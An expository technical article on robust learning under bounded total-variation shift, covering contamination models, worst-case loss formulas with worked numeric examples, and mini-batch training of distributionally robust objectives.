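# Learning under bounded total-variation shift: robustness to data manipulation by a minority and its cost in accuracy

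## Total-variation distance and the two ways data can shift

A machine-learning system fits a model to data and then applies the model to new cases. The standard guarantees for this procedure assume that the training data and the new cases come from the same source, but often they do not. Populations change between training and use, and some of the people who supply the data may falsify it. Learning under bounded total-variation shift assumes only that the sources differ by no more than a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. This amount is roughly the share of the data that has changed.

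The subject draws on robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization. Robust statistics has studied samples that contain bad records since the 1960s. Distributionally robust optimization comes from operations research. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Data poisoning has since become a practical problem for both fields. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), Diakonikolas and Kane point to attacks in which a small fraction of fake records substantially degrades the learned model. Such an attack may come from a manipulating minority, a fraction α of the contributors who alter their data by a common plan.

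### Losses and two ways to train

Call one record an outcome, $z$. It might be an email together with the label "spam". A distribution assigns a probability to every event, that is, to every set of outcomes. A loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the outcome $z$, and the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]$ is its average when outcomes follow the distribution $P$. The learner would like to minimize the expected loss but does not know $P$. It has only a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training, minimizes the average over that sample:

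$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i).$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from a whole set $\mathcal{B}$ of distributions and minimizes the largest expected loss that any of them produces:

$$\min_\theta \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

Usually $\mathcal{B}$ is a ball containing every distribution within some radius $r$ of a centre. When $r=0$ and the centre is the sample, DRO is the same as ERM. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a middle ground between planning for one assumed distribution, which is fragile if that distribution is wrong, and planning for the single worst outcome, which can be far too cautious.

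A very small example is enough to show most of what follows. Suppose 90% of outcomes are 0 and 10% are 1, and the model is a single constant $c$ that predicts every outcome under squared loss. The mean loss is

$$0.9\,c^2+0.1\,(1-c)^2 = c^2-0.2c+0.1,$$

and its minimum is at $c=0.1$, where it equals 0.09. So ERM gives $c=0.1$. The average conceals a very uneven fit, since each 0 costs 0.01 and each 1 costs 0.81. The ones make up a tenth of the data and account for nine tenths of the loss. They may be a real subgroup that the model serves badly, or they may be the work of a manipulating minority. The numbers are the same either way.

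### Three descriptions of one distance

The total-variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_B |P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

The total-variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. If it is 0.1, the probability of any event differs between them by at most ten percentage points.

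When outcomes have individual probabilities $p(z)$ and $q(z)$, the same quantity is half the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|.$$

The factor of one half is needed because the L1 sum counts the discrepancy twice. The event with the largest difference consists of the outcomes where $p$ exceeds $q$. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the surplus on that event equals the shortfall everywhere else. Some papers leave out the factor, which gives a distance that runs from 0 to 2.

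The description that does most of the work in proofs involves drawing from both distributions together. Let $X$ follow $P$ and $Y$ follow $Q$, and let the two draws depend on each other in any way at all, so long as each on its own has the right distribution. Probabilists call such an arrangement a coupling. Total-variation distance is the smallest probability of disagreement, $\Pr(X\neq Y)$, that any coupling achieves. No coupling can do better, because for every event $B$

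$$P(B)-Q(B)=\Pr(X\in B)-\Pr(Y\in B)\le \Pr(X\in B,\,Y\notin B)\le\Pr(X\neq Y).$$

One coupling makes $X$ and $Y$ differ with probability exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The two distributions overlap in a mass of $\sum_z\min(p(z),q(z))=1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. With that probability, we draw one outcome from the overlap and use it for both $X$ and $Y$. Otherwise we draw $X$ from what remains of $P$ and $Y$ from what remains of $Q$, which have no outcomes in common.

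A coupling can also describe manipulation by a minority. It pairs the record each contributor would honestly have supplied with the one they submit. The two records differ for at most a fraction α of contributors, so the submitted data are within TV distance α of the honest data, regardless of who is in the minority or how they manipulate their records.

### What the distance limits

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Then for any fixed model

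$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\bigr|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The proof uses the coupling that minimizes $\Pr(X\neq Y)$ and writes the difference on the left as $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)-\ell(Y)]$. The difference inside the expectation is zero when $X=Y$ and lies between −1 and 1 otherwise, so the absolute value of the expectation is at most $\Pr(X\neq Y)$, which equals $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ for this coupling. No smaller bound holds for every such loss, because a loss equal to 1 on the event where $P$ and $Q$ differ most, and 0 elsewhere, attains this one. In the example, turning all the ones into zeros moves the distribution by 0.1 in total variation, and the mean loss of $c=0.1$ falls by 0.08, from 0.09 to 0.01.

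If the loss runs from 0 to $M$, the right-hand side of the bound becomes $M$ times the distance. The bound gives no guarantee for an unbounded loss such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, unless the loss is capped.

The bound also applies to an average over all cases, so a small radius is compatible with a planted association on rare inputs. Suppose an input pattern occurs in one clean case in a thousand. Changing every label attached to it moves the distribution by at most 0.001. A classifier that had been right on all of those inputs could now be wrong on all of them, and its overall error rate would rise by only 0.001.

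Total-variation (TV) distance does not depend on how far a record moves, unlike Wasserstein distance, the other common choice in DRO. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand and a coupling as a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. The smallest possible average distance travelled, taken over all the grains, is the Wasserstein distance (of order one). The smallest fraction of grains that must move is the TV distance. If every record starts at 0 and a tenth of them change to 1, both distances are 0.1. If that tenth change to 1,000 instead, TV stays at 0.1 but the Wasserstein distance rises to 100. If every record changes from 0 to 0.001, TV is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, call large changes to a few records global corruption and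 small changes to many records local corruption. A minority that can submit whatever it likes, but cannot alter anyone else's data, causes global corruption, so total variation is the natural measure for it.

### Three models of corruption

Write $P_0$ for the clean distribution, the one that nobody has manipulated, and $P$ for the training distribution from which the learner samples. Peter Huber's 1964 model makes the training distribution a mixture:

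$$P=(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha R,$$

where $R$ is any distribution the adversary likes. For every event $B$ this gives $P(B)-P_0(B)=\alpha\,(R(B)-P_0(B))$, and since two probabilities never differ by more than 1, the mixture lies within TV distance α of $P_0$. The running example has this form if the clean outcomes are all 0, $R$ puts everything on 1, and α is 0.1.

TV contamination, which David Donoho and Richard Liu studied in 1988, allows every $P$ with $\mathrm{TV}(P,P_0)\le\alpha$. Diakonikolas and Kane note that this is strictly stronger than Huber's model, because the adversary may remove clean data as well as add bad data. Now suppose the 1s are genuine, so that $P_0$ itself is 90% 0s and 10% 1s, and everyone who would have reported a 1 reports 0 instead. The learner then sees only 0s. This all-zero distribution is at TV distance 0.1 from $P_0$, but no Huber mixture with $\alpha$ below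 1 can produce it, since a mixture always keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of the genuine 1s. Huber's model therefore suits manipulators who resemble the rest of the population, but the learner needs the TV model when they all come from one subgroup and hide that subgroup's data.

The strong contamination model gives the adversary more information. The adversary inspects $n$ clean records drawn from $P_0$, then replaces up to $\alpha n$ of its choice with arbitrary records. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, restate this as a bound of $\alpha$ on the total-variation distance between the empirical distributions of the clean and corrupted samples. The records the learner receives are no longer independent, which breaks many standard proofs.

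The models also differ in how many records can be bad. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the strong model caps this number, whereas in Huber's mixture it is random and only its average is $\alpha n$. The difference matters little in a large sample. With 10,000 records and $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixture yields about 1,000 bad records, give or take 30. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) accordingly treats Huber's model as the strong model with a very slightly larger fraction of bad records.

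*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares an adversary who must commit to a distribution $P$ in advance with one who sees the sample first. To defend against the second, the learner can collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random subset of it. If the algorithm withstands the committed adversary on $n$ records, the subsampled version does almost equally well against the one who sees the sample, provided the larger sample grows roughly as $n^4$ (with a further factor that depends on how many values the adversary can give a record). An algorithm that needs a thousand records would then require a trillion or more, so the equivalence is mostly theoretical. Some increase is unavoidable, though. Blanc and Valiant describe a task, estimating how many of $N$ possible values a uniform distribution uses, that takes about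 $\sqrt N$ records when the adversary commits to its deletions in advance and about $N$ when it sees the sample first. They also cite later work showing that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, no finite amount of data can close the gap. A guarantee proved for TV contamination therefore carries over to the stronger adversary when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but a learner with a fixed dataset may have too few records to use it.

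### Change after training and change before it

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish two problems by when the distribution changes. With a shifted test distribution, the training data are clean, so $P=P_0$, and the trained model is then tested on another distribution within distance $r$ of $P$. With manipulated training data, $P$ already differs from $P_0$ by up to $r$, and the trained model is tested on $P_0$. If both occur, the distances at worst add up, so manipulation of size $\alpha$ followed by a shift of size $r$ leaves the test distribution within $\alpha+r$ of the training distribution.

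Total-variation distance is symmetric, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)$, so in either problem the distribution that matters lies in the same ball around $P$, and the inequality for bounded losses applies. A learner who minimizes the largest expected loss over the ball therefore gets a valid guarantee for clean data even after manipulation, because $P_0$ is in the ball. The guarantee may be weak, however, because it must also hold for every other distribution in the ball.

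The order of moves explains why a learner might do better. A shift at test time comes after the learner has committed to a model, and it may be the shift that hurts that particular model most. Hence the minimum over models of a maximum over distributions, which is pessimistic learning. Manipulation comes before the learner acts. The clean distribution is already fixed and will not react to the chosen model, so the learner can try to undo the damage. For this case Blanchet and colleagues propose optimistic learning, which minimizes over both:

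$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

They offer the order of moves as a motivation for this rule but do not claim that it is conclusive. Optimistic learning assumes that the records a model fits badly are the bad records, which can be wrong because those records may belong to a genuine subgroup.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a single enlarged ball should not be used to handle both bad training records and test-time shift. They examine an earlier method that does this with a mixture of total-variation and Wasserstein distance. They prove that, as its allowance for test-time shift goes to zero, the method puts its weight on the worst-fitted data, the records most likely to be bad, when it should reduce to ordinary protection against bad training records.

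In the example, if outcomes can only be 0 or 1, a ball of radius 0.1 around the training distribution contains every distribution in which the share of ones is between 0 and 20%. If the ones are a real subgroup whose share doubles after training, the best constant is 0.2, with a mean loss of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for the ERM answer of 0.1. If a minority fabricated the ones and the clean outcomes are all 0, the best constant is 0, with no loss, compared with 0.01 for ERM. Giving the ones more weight raises $c$, and discarding them (called trimming in robust statistics) lowers it to 0. Choosing 0.2 when the ones are fabricated gives a loss of 0.04, four times that of ERM, and choosing 0 when the subgroup has doubled gives a loss of 0.20. More records from the same source would not help the learner choose, because the training distribution is the same in both cases, so the learner has to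 know something about where the ones came from.

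## The worst-case loss within a total-variation bound

Pessimistic learning requires, for each candidate model, the largest expected loss that any distribution within the radius can produce. Fix one model, write $\ell(z)$ for its loss on the outcome $z$, and define

$$V(r)=\sup\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] : \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le r\}.$$

The search covers every distribution in the ball, which can involve infinitely many unknowns. For total variation it still has a short exact solution, because we can easily work out what an adversary with a budget of $r$ would do.

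### The adversary's best move

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes with losses 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0, so the expected loss is 0.55. A radius of $r=0.2$ lets the adversary move up to 0.2 of the probability between outcomes. Moving a small probability $m$ from an outcome with loss $a$ to one with loss $b$ raises the expected loss by $m(b-a)$, so the adversary gains most by moving probability from the lowest losses to the highest. Here, the adversary moves all the probability on losses 0.1 and 0.2 to the outcome with loss 1.0. The probability left in place contributes $0.1\times(0.3+\dots+1.0)=0.52$ to the expected loss and the moved probability contributes $0.2\times 1.0=0.2$, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.72.

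To write this in general, let $M$ be the largest loss over all possible outcomes, and let the tail average at level $q$, written $\mathrm{CVaR}_q$ (for conditional value-at-risk), be the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction $q$ of the data. Then

$$V(r)=r\,M+(1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(\ell).$$

In the example, the worst-fitted 80% of outcomes have losses from 0.3 to 1.0 and a tail average of 0.65, so the worst-case loss is $0.2\times1.0+0.8\times0.65=0.72$. If the budget covers only part of an outcome's probability, the adversary moves only that part. With $r=0.15$, the adversary moves all of the probability from the outcome with loss 0.1 and half from the outcome with loss 0.2, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.68.

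The formula gives the ordinary mean loss at $r=0$ and approaches the largest loss as $r$ approaches 1, so DRO lies between these two extremes.

### Why no other move does better

The proof uses the overlap between two distributions. Let $Q$ be any distribution within distance $r$ of $P$. The two share a mass of at least $1-r$, so we can pick out a part of that shared mass, with weights $m(z)\le p(z)$, whose total is exactly $1-r$. The rest of $Q$ has mass $r$, and no outcome in it has a loss above $M$. Therefore

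$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le \sum_z m(z)\,\ell(z)+r\,M.$$

The weights $m$ describe a piece of $P$ with mass $1-r$. The largest total loss of any such piece is $(1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(\ell)$. So $V(r)$ cannot exceed the formula, and the adversary's move reaches it, or comes arbitrarily close if no single outcome attains $M$.

A second way of writing the result is more useful for computation. For any number $\tau$ and any piece $m$ of mass $1-r$,

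$$\sum_z m(z)\,\ell(z)=(1-r)\tau+\sum_z m(z)\,(\ell(z)-\tau)\le(1-r)\tau+\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell-\tau,0)].$$

Equality holds when $m$ includes everything with a loss above $\tau$ and nothing with a loss below it. This gives

$$V(r)=\min_\tau\Bigl\{\,r\,M+(1-r)\,\tau+\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell-\tau,0)]\Bigr\}.$$

The maximization over distributions is now a minimization over one number, $\tau$. Every $\tau$ gives a valid upper bound, and the best $\tau$ is the loss at which the adversary stops removing probability. In the ten-loss example, any $\tau$ between 0.2 and 0.3 gives the minimum, 0.72, whereas $\tau=0.5$ gives 0.75. A learner can minimize over $\tau$ and the model's parameters together, and the stochastic training methods described later build on this joint minimization.

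Kuhn and colleagues reach the same expression by Lagrangian duality, which attaches a price to each constraint. One price, $\lambda_0$, belongs to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, and the other, $\lambda\ge 0$, to the total-variation budget. For total variation the dual problem is to minimize

$$\lambda_0+\lambda\bigl(r-\tfrac12\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\max(\ell-\lambda_0+\tfrac{\lambda}{2},0)\bigr]$$

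subject to $\lambda_0+\lambda/2\ge M$. This expression never falls as $\lambda_0$ rises, so the best $\lambda_0$ is the smallest allowed, $M-\lambda/2$. Substituting it and writing $\tau=M-\lambda$ gives the one-number formula above. The price $\lambda=M-\tau$ measures how fast the worst case grows per unit of extra radius. At $r=0.2$ in the example it lies between 0.7 and 0.8: the last probability the adversary moved came from a loss of 0.2 and gained 0.8 per unit, and the next would come from a loss of 0.3 and gain 0.7.

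The sentence after this result, Proposition 6.13 in Kuhn and colleagues, describes the adversary's move differently, apparently by mistake. It says that, for losses with a continuous distribution, the worst distribution arises by shifting the mass of all outcomes with losses at or above a certain quantile to the outcome with the highest loss. By their own definitions, those outcomes carry mass $1-r$, not $r$. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $r=0.2$, the adversary would move everything with a loss above 0.2, which is 80% of the probability and four times the budget, for an expected loss of 0.82. The proposition's formula gives $0.2+0.8\times0.6=0.68$. Their proof agrees with the formula, since the distribution it constructs removes the outcomes below the quantile (and, where needed, part of those exactly at it). Nothing else in the result depends on the sentence.

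### A simpler bound

No unit of probability can gain more than the difference between the largest and the smallest loss, so

$$V(r)\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+r\,(\max\ell-\min\ell).$$

For the ten losses this gives $0.55+0.2\times0.9=0.73$, slightly above the true 0.72. Moving the first tenth of probability adds 0.9 per unit to the expected loss, but this empties the outcome with loss 0.1, so the second tenth adds only 0.8 per unit. The bound is exact as long as the outcomes with the smallest loss have a combined probability of at least $r$, because the adversary can then take all the probability it moves from them. For the ten losses, this requires $r\le0.1$. For a loss that counts errors, it requires the model to classify at least a share $r$ of the data correctly.

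*Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (Husain, Nguyen and van den Hengel, 2022) presents the simpler expression as the exact worst case for every bounded function. (The paper maximizes a reward, so the term is subtracted, and its radius runs from 0 to 2.) The ten losses are a counterexample. The paper's derivation in effect allows negative probabilities. If the adversary could take 0.2 from the outcome with loss 0.1 and probability 0.1, that outcome would be left with a probability of −0.1, and the expected loss would indeed be 0.73. The quantity the paper optimizes is still a valid guarantee, but a little too cautious.

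The simpler bound is the tangent at $r=0$ to the curve of worst-case loss against the radius. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) define the worst-case sensitivity of a decision as the rate at which its worst-case loss rises as the radius leaves zero. For total variation, this rate is the maximum loss minus the minimum loss. They also note that the worst-case loss is a concave function of the radius, so it rises most steeply at the start and then flattens. The gap between the curve and the simpler bound therefore widens as the radius grows.

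Their comparison with other distances shows a weakness of total variation: its sensitivity depends on the largest cost, however rare that cost is. For smooth divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, which also compare the probabilities of each outcome, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the cost, which gives rare costs less weight. Suppose one record in a million has a loss of 100 and the rest follow the ten-loss example. The standard deviation rises from about 0.29 to 0.30, while the total-variation sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 99.9. The worst-case loss at $r=0.2$ rises from 0.72 to about 20.5, because the adversary can make that one record a fifth of the data.

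### Full and restricted balls

The maximum loss $M$ is taken over all outcomes, including those with probability zero under $P$, because the full ball includes distributions that put probability on them. A restricted ball contains only the distributions within the radius that reweight outcomes already possible under $P$. Its formula is the same except that the essential supremum, the largest loss that $P$ can produce, replaces $M$ in the first term. Kuhn and colleagues credit this formula to Jiang and Guan and to Shapiro. If an eleventh outcome with a loss of 3 is conceivable but has probability zero under $P$, the worst case at $r=0.2$ is $0.2\times3+0.52=1.12$ over the full ball and still 0.72 over the restricted one.

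According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature uses the restricted ball. One attraction is that it makes computation easier. When the centre is a training sample, the adversary can only reweight the sample's records, so there is one unknown weight per record. The full ball appears where new outcomes are a real concern. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) considers an agent that learns in a simulator and then acts in the real world, where friction or sensor noise may differ. For each state and action, the simulator gives a distribution over next states. The real distribution can be any distribution over the whole set of states within a fixed total-variation radius of the simulator's, so the agent has to prepare for transitions that the simulator never makes.

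When training data are manipulated, the choice of ball determines whether the guarantee covers the clean distribution $P_0$. Under Huber's mixture, every outcome keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its clean probability, so every outcome possible under $P_0$ is also possible under $P$, and $P_0$ lies in the restricted ball of radius $\alpha$. Under the wider total-variation model, $P_0$ can lie outside the restricted ball. For example, if a minority hides all the 1s, the restricted ball around the all-zero training distribution contains only that distribution, whatever the radius, and a guarantee over it does not cover the hidden subgroup. The full ball still contains $P_0$.

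The price of the full ball is that it needs a largest loss. Suppose the loss is unbounded, so that for any number $K$ some outcome $z_K$ has a loss above $K$. The adversary can mix $P$ with that single outcome:

$$Q=(1-r)P+r\,\delta_{z_K},$$

where $\delta_{z_K}$ is the distribution that always produces $z_K$. This $Q$ is within distance $r$ of $P$, and for a nonnegative loss its expected loss is at least $rK$. Since $K$ can be as large as one likes, $V(r)$ is infinite for every $r>0$, however small. In the dual problem the same failure appears as a constraint, $\lambda_0+\lambda/2\ge M$, that no finite prices satisfy. Cross-entropy has this defect for an ordinary linear classifier, because inputs far enough on the wrong side of the boundary make the loss arbitrarily large. Almost every model then has the same infinite worst case, and minimizing it gives the learner no way to choose between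 them.

A learner can avoid this by capping the loss or by limiting the possible outcomes. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, the loss is already bounded, because the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, so its total is between 0 and $H$. Centring a restricted ball on a finite sample also keeps the worst case finite, though the largest loss in the sample then has a weight of at least $r$. Restricting the ball does not help if $P$ itself produces unbounded losses, as a long-tailed distribution can.

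### What the form of the contamination adds

The total-variation bound uses only the amount of contamination. Huber's mixture, $P=(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha R$, also limits its form, and this gives a tighter bound. The mixture implies $(1-\alpha)\,p_0(z)\le p(z)$ for every outcome, so the clean distribution, scaled down by $1-\alpha$, is a piece of $P$ with mass $1-\alpha$. No such piece has a larger average loss than the worst-fitted one. Hence

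$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}(\ell),$$

where the tail average is taken over the training distribution. With the ten losses and $\alpha=0.2$, the clean loss is at most 0.65, compared with 0.72 when the learner knows only the distance. The bound is attained when the contaminating distribution $R$ consists of the two best-fitted outcomes, so that the clean data are the other eight.

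The term with the maximum has disappeared because the learner no longer has to allow for clean outcomes that the adversary removed. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) replaces each clean training record, independently and with a fixed probability, by a draw from an arbitrary distribution. Chance decides which records are replaced, so the surviving records are a fair sample of the clean distribution, and the adversary controls only the replacements. Under total-variation contamination, the adversary also chooses which records to remove.

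The table gives the bounds for the ten losses at several levels of contamination. The last column is valid only for the mixture.

| Share changed ($r$ or $\alpha$) | Simpler bound | Exact worst case over the ball | Bound under Huber's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

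The advantage of the mixture is $\alpha\,(M-\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha})$, so it matters most when the largest possible loss $M$ is far above the tail average $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}$. If the loss is nonnegative and the mean training loss is finite, the mixture's bound stays finite even when the loss is unbounded, because the tail average is at most the mean divided by $1-\alpha$ (in the example, $0.55/0.8\approx0.69$).

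Both bounds require a value for the share changed. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) raises the same difficulty about an earlier estimation procedure, which depends on knowing the contamination proportion. A wrong assumption about the form of the change can do more damage than a slightly wrong share. In the earlier example, the minority reports every 1 as a 0. A model that predicts 0 then fits the training data perfectly, so the tail average is 0 at every level and the mixture bound on the clean loss is 0. The true clean loss is 0.1, since a tenth of the clean outcomes are ones and the model has a loss of 1 on each. The full-ball formula with $r=0.1$ gives the correct value, $0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1$.

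### The pessimistic constant

The formula can now solve the running example, in which 90% of outcomes are 0, 10% are 1, and the model predicts a constant $c$ under squared loss. Let $r=0.1$ and suppose that no other outcomes are possible. For $c$ below one half the zeros have the smaller loss, so the adversary turns a tenth of the data from zeros into ones:

$$V(0.1)=0.8\,c^2+0.2\,(1-c)^2=c^2-0.4c+0.2.$$

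This worst-case loss is smallest at $c=0.2$, where it equals 0.16. For $c$ above one half, the ones have the smaller loss, so the adversary turns them all into zeros. The worst-case loss is then $c^2$, which is more than 0.25. The pessimistic constant is therefore 0.2, twice the ERM answer of 0.1.

The simpler bound is exact for $c$ up to one half, since the zeros make up far more than a tenth of the data. Pessimistic learning therefore minimizes the mean loss plus 0.1 times the gap between the two losses, which is $1-2c$. Raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the mean loss on the training distribution from 0.09 to 0.10 and narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.6. Gotoh and colleagues regard this trade-off as the essence of DRO, which accepts a slightly worse average in return for less sensitivity to errors in the assumed distribution. With a larger radius $r$, the best constant becomes $0.1+r$ until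 it reaches one half at $r=0.4$. It stays there for any larger radius because predicting one half gives a loss of 0.25 on zeros and ones alike.

These results depend on outcomes being 0 or 1. If the learner allows for any outcome between 0 and 10, the full ball of radius 0.1 includes distributions in which a tenth of the data are tens. Near the solution, the adversary moves the ones to 10, so the worst-case loss is $0.9\,c^2+0.1\,(10-c)^2$ and the pessimistic constant is 1.0, ten times the ERM answer. The mean loss on the training distribution rises from 0.09 to 0.90, even though no 10 appears in the data. With an upper limit of 1,000, the constant would be 100. The restricted ball gives a constant of 0.2 in every case.

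## Training against the worst case and choosing the radius

A short calculation gives the pessimistic constant, but training a model with many parameters takes many small steps. The one-number formula for the worst-case loss makes this an ordinary minimization with one extra variable, the threshold $\tau$. For a dataset of $N$ records, the learner solves

$$\min_{\theta,\tau}\Bigl\{r\,M(\theta)+(1-r)\,\tau+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\bigl(\ell(\theta,z_i)-\tau,\,0\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

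where $M(\theta)$ is the model's largest loss on any allowed outcome (for the restricted ball, on any record in the dataset). If the loss is convex in θ, so that every local minimum is a global one, then the whole expression is convex in θ and τ together, and standard gradient methods can minimize it.

### One update

Gradient descent changes each variable in proportion to the objective's slope in that variable. For τ, that slope is $1-r$ minus the share of records whose loss exceeds τ. So τ falls when the share is below $1-r$, rises when it is above, and settles when the two are equal. Suppose the losses are the ten values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, with $r=0.2$ and a starting value of $\tau=0.5$. Half the losses exceed 0.5, so the slope is $0.8-0.5=0.3$, and a step of size 1 lowers τ to 0.2. This reduces the objective from 0.75 to the exact worst case, 0.72, before the model changes.

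The parameters θ move in the direction opposite to

$$r\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z_{\max})+\frac1N\sum_{i:\,\ell(\theta,z_i)>\tau}\nabla\ell(\theta,z_i),$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the worst-fitted record. Records with losses below τ contribute nothing. Each record above τ counts once, with the same weight $1/N$ as in ERM. The worst-fitted record also gets an extra weight of $r$, however large the dataset is. With 10,000 records and $r=0.1$, once τ has settled, the update ignores 1,000 records, counts 8,999 once, and counts one record 1,001 times. If that record is a typing error, a tenth of the update goes into fitting a typing error.

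The maximum term does not affect training when the learner caps the loss at 1 and uses the full ball, and for every model some conceivable outcome reaches the cap. Then $M(\theta)=1$ for all parameters, so the term raises the guaranteed loss but does not change the update. Training therefore minimizes the tail average at level $1-r$. This average is also the bound under Huber's mixture, so the two assumptions about the contamination lead to the same model, although their guarantees differ.

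### Why small batches underestimate the worst case

Computing all $N$ losses for every update is slow, so in practice each update uses a small random batch of $n$ records. The batch's mean loss, which ERM uses, is an unbiased estimate of the mean over all $N$ records, but its tail average is a biased estimate of the full tail average.

Suppose a tenth of the records have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, so the tail average at level 0.1 is 1. In a batch of ten, the worst-fitted tenth is a single record. About 35% of such batches contain no record with loss 1, so the batch estimate averages 0.65. It averages 0.88 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

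The error always has this sign because the full dataset uses one τ for all records, whereas each batch has its own best τ, and the average of separate minima is never above the minimum of the average. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (their η is τ here) and also bound the error. For a loss between 0 and $B$ and a tail average at level $q$, the shortfall is at most of order $B/\sqrt{qn}$. Here $qn$ is the number of batch records in the tail, so a small $q$ requires a large batch.

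The maximum is harder still to estimate from a batch. In the earlier example, one record in a million raised the worst case at $r=0.2$ from 0.72 to about 20.5. A batch of 100 contains such a record about once in ten thousand draws. Almost every update therefore uses a worst case near 0.72, while the rare update that includes such a record puts more than a fifth of its weight on it. Averaged over batches, the objective is still about 0.72. Small batches thus replace the total-variation worst case with a milder objective. This may be welcome in practice, but the guarantee for the full ball no longer applies to the value reported during training.

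For losses without such isolated peaks, Levy and colleagues have a better bound. If the records are ranked by loss and moving up the ranking by 1% of the records never raises the loss by more than $G/100$, the shortfall is at most of order $G/n$. This bound holds for a broad family of worst-case objectives, including the one over the restricted total-variation ball. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $G=1$ and a batch of 100 is off by roughly 0.01. With the one-in-a-million record, $G$ is so large that the bound is useless.

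### The mini-batch method

The training method that Levy and colleagues analyse is simple:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the loss of each record in it.
2. Find the least favourable weights for that batch. For the tail average at level $q$, no record may have more than $1/q$ times its ordinary weight.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, and repeat with a new batch.

For convex losses with bounded slope, coming within ε of the best possible tail average takes on the order of $1/(q\varepsilon^2)$ single-record gradients, regardless of the size of the dataset or the number of parameters. ERM takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a tail level of $q = 0.2$ requires roughly five times as many gradients. A method that goes through all $N$ records at each step takes about $N/\varepsilon^2$. The earlier approach, which ran stochastic gradient descent on θ and τ together, had a guarantee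 of order $1/(q^2\varepsilon^2)$.

The plain mini-batch method attains the $1/(q\varepsilon^2)$ rate only under extra smoothness conditions. A variant attains it without them, up to logarithmic factors, by using many small batches and a few large ones. It adds a scaled-up correction from the large batches, so that its estimate matches a large-batch estimate on average but takes a fraction of the computation. Levy and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about the losses by sampling records can do substantially better in the worst case.

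The experiments used linear classifiers trained on features from existing neural networks, with two datasets, ImageNet photographs and a mix of handwritten and typed digits. The shortfall from small batches was far less harmful than the theory allows. It was fairly small for essentially every batch size above 10, with one exception for a different type of ball. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the optimum with 9 to 36 times less computation than full passes through the data. The variant with corrections converged more slowly than plain batches because its gradients were noisier.

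Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply the same method to language models, using a total-variation ball for the models that score answers according to human preferences. They compute the weights for each batch with a general-purpose convex solver, although sorting the losses would be enough.

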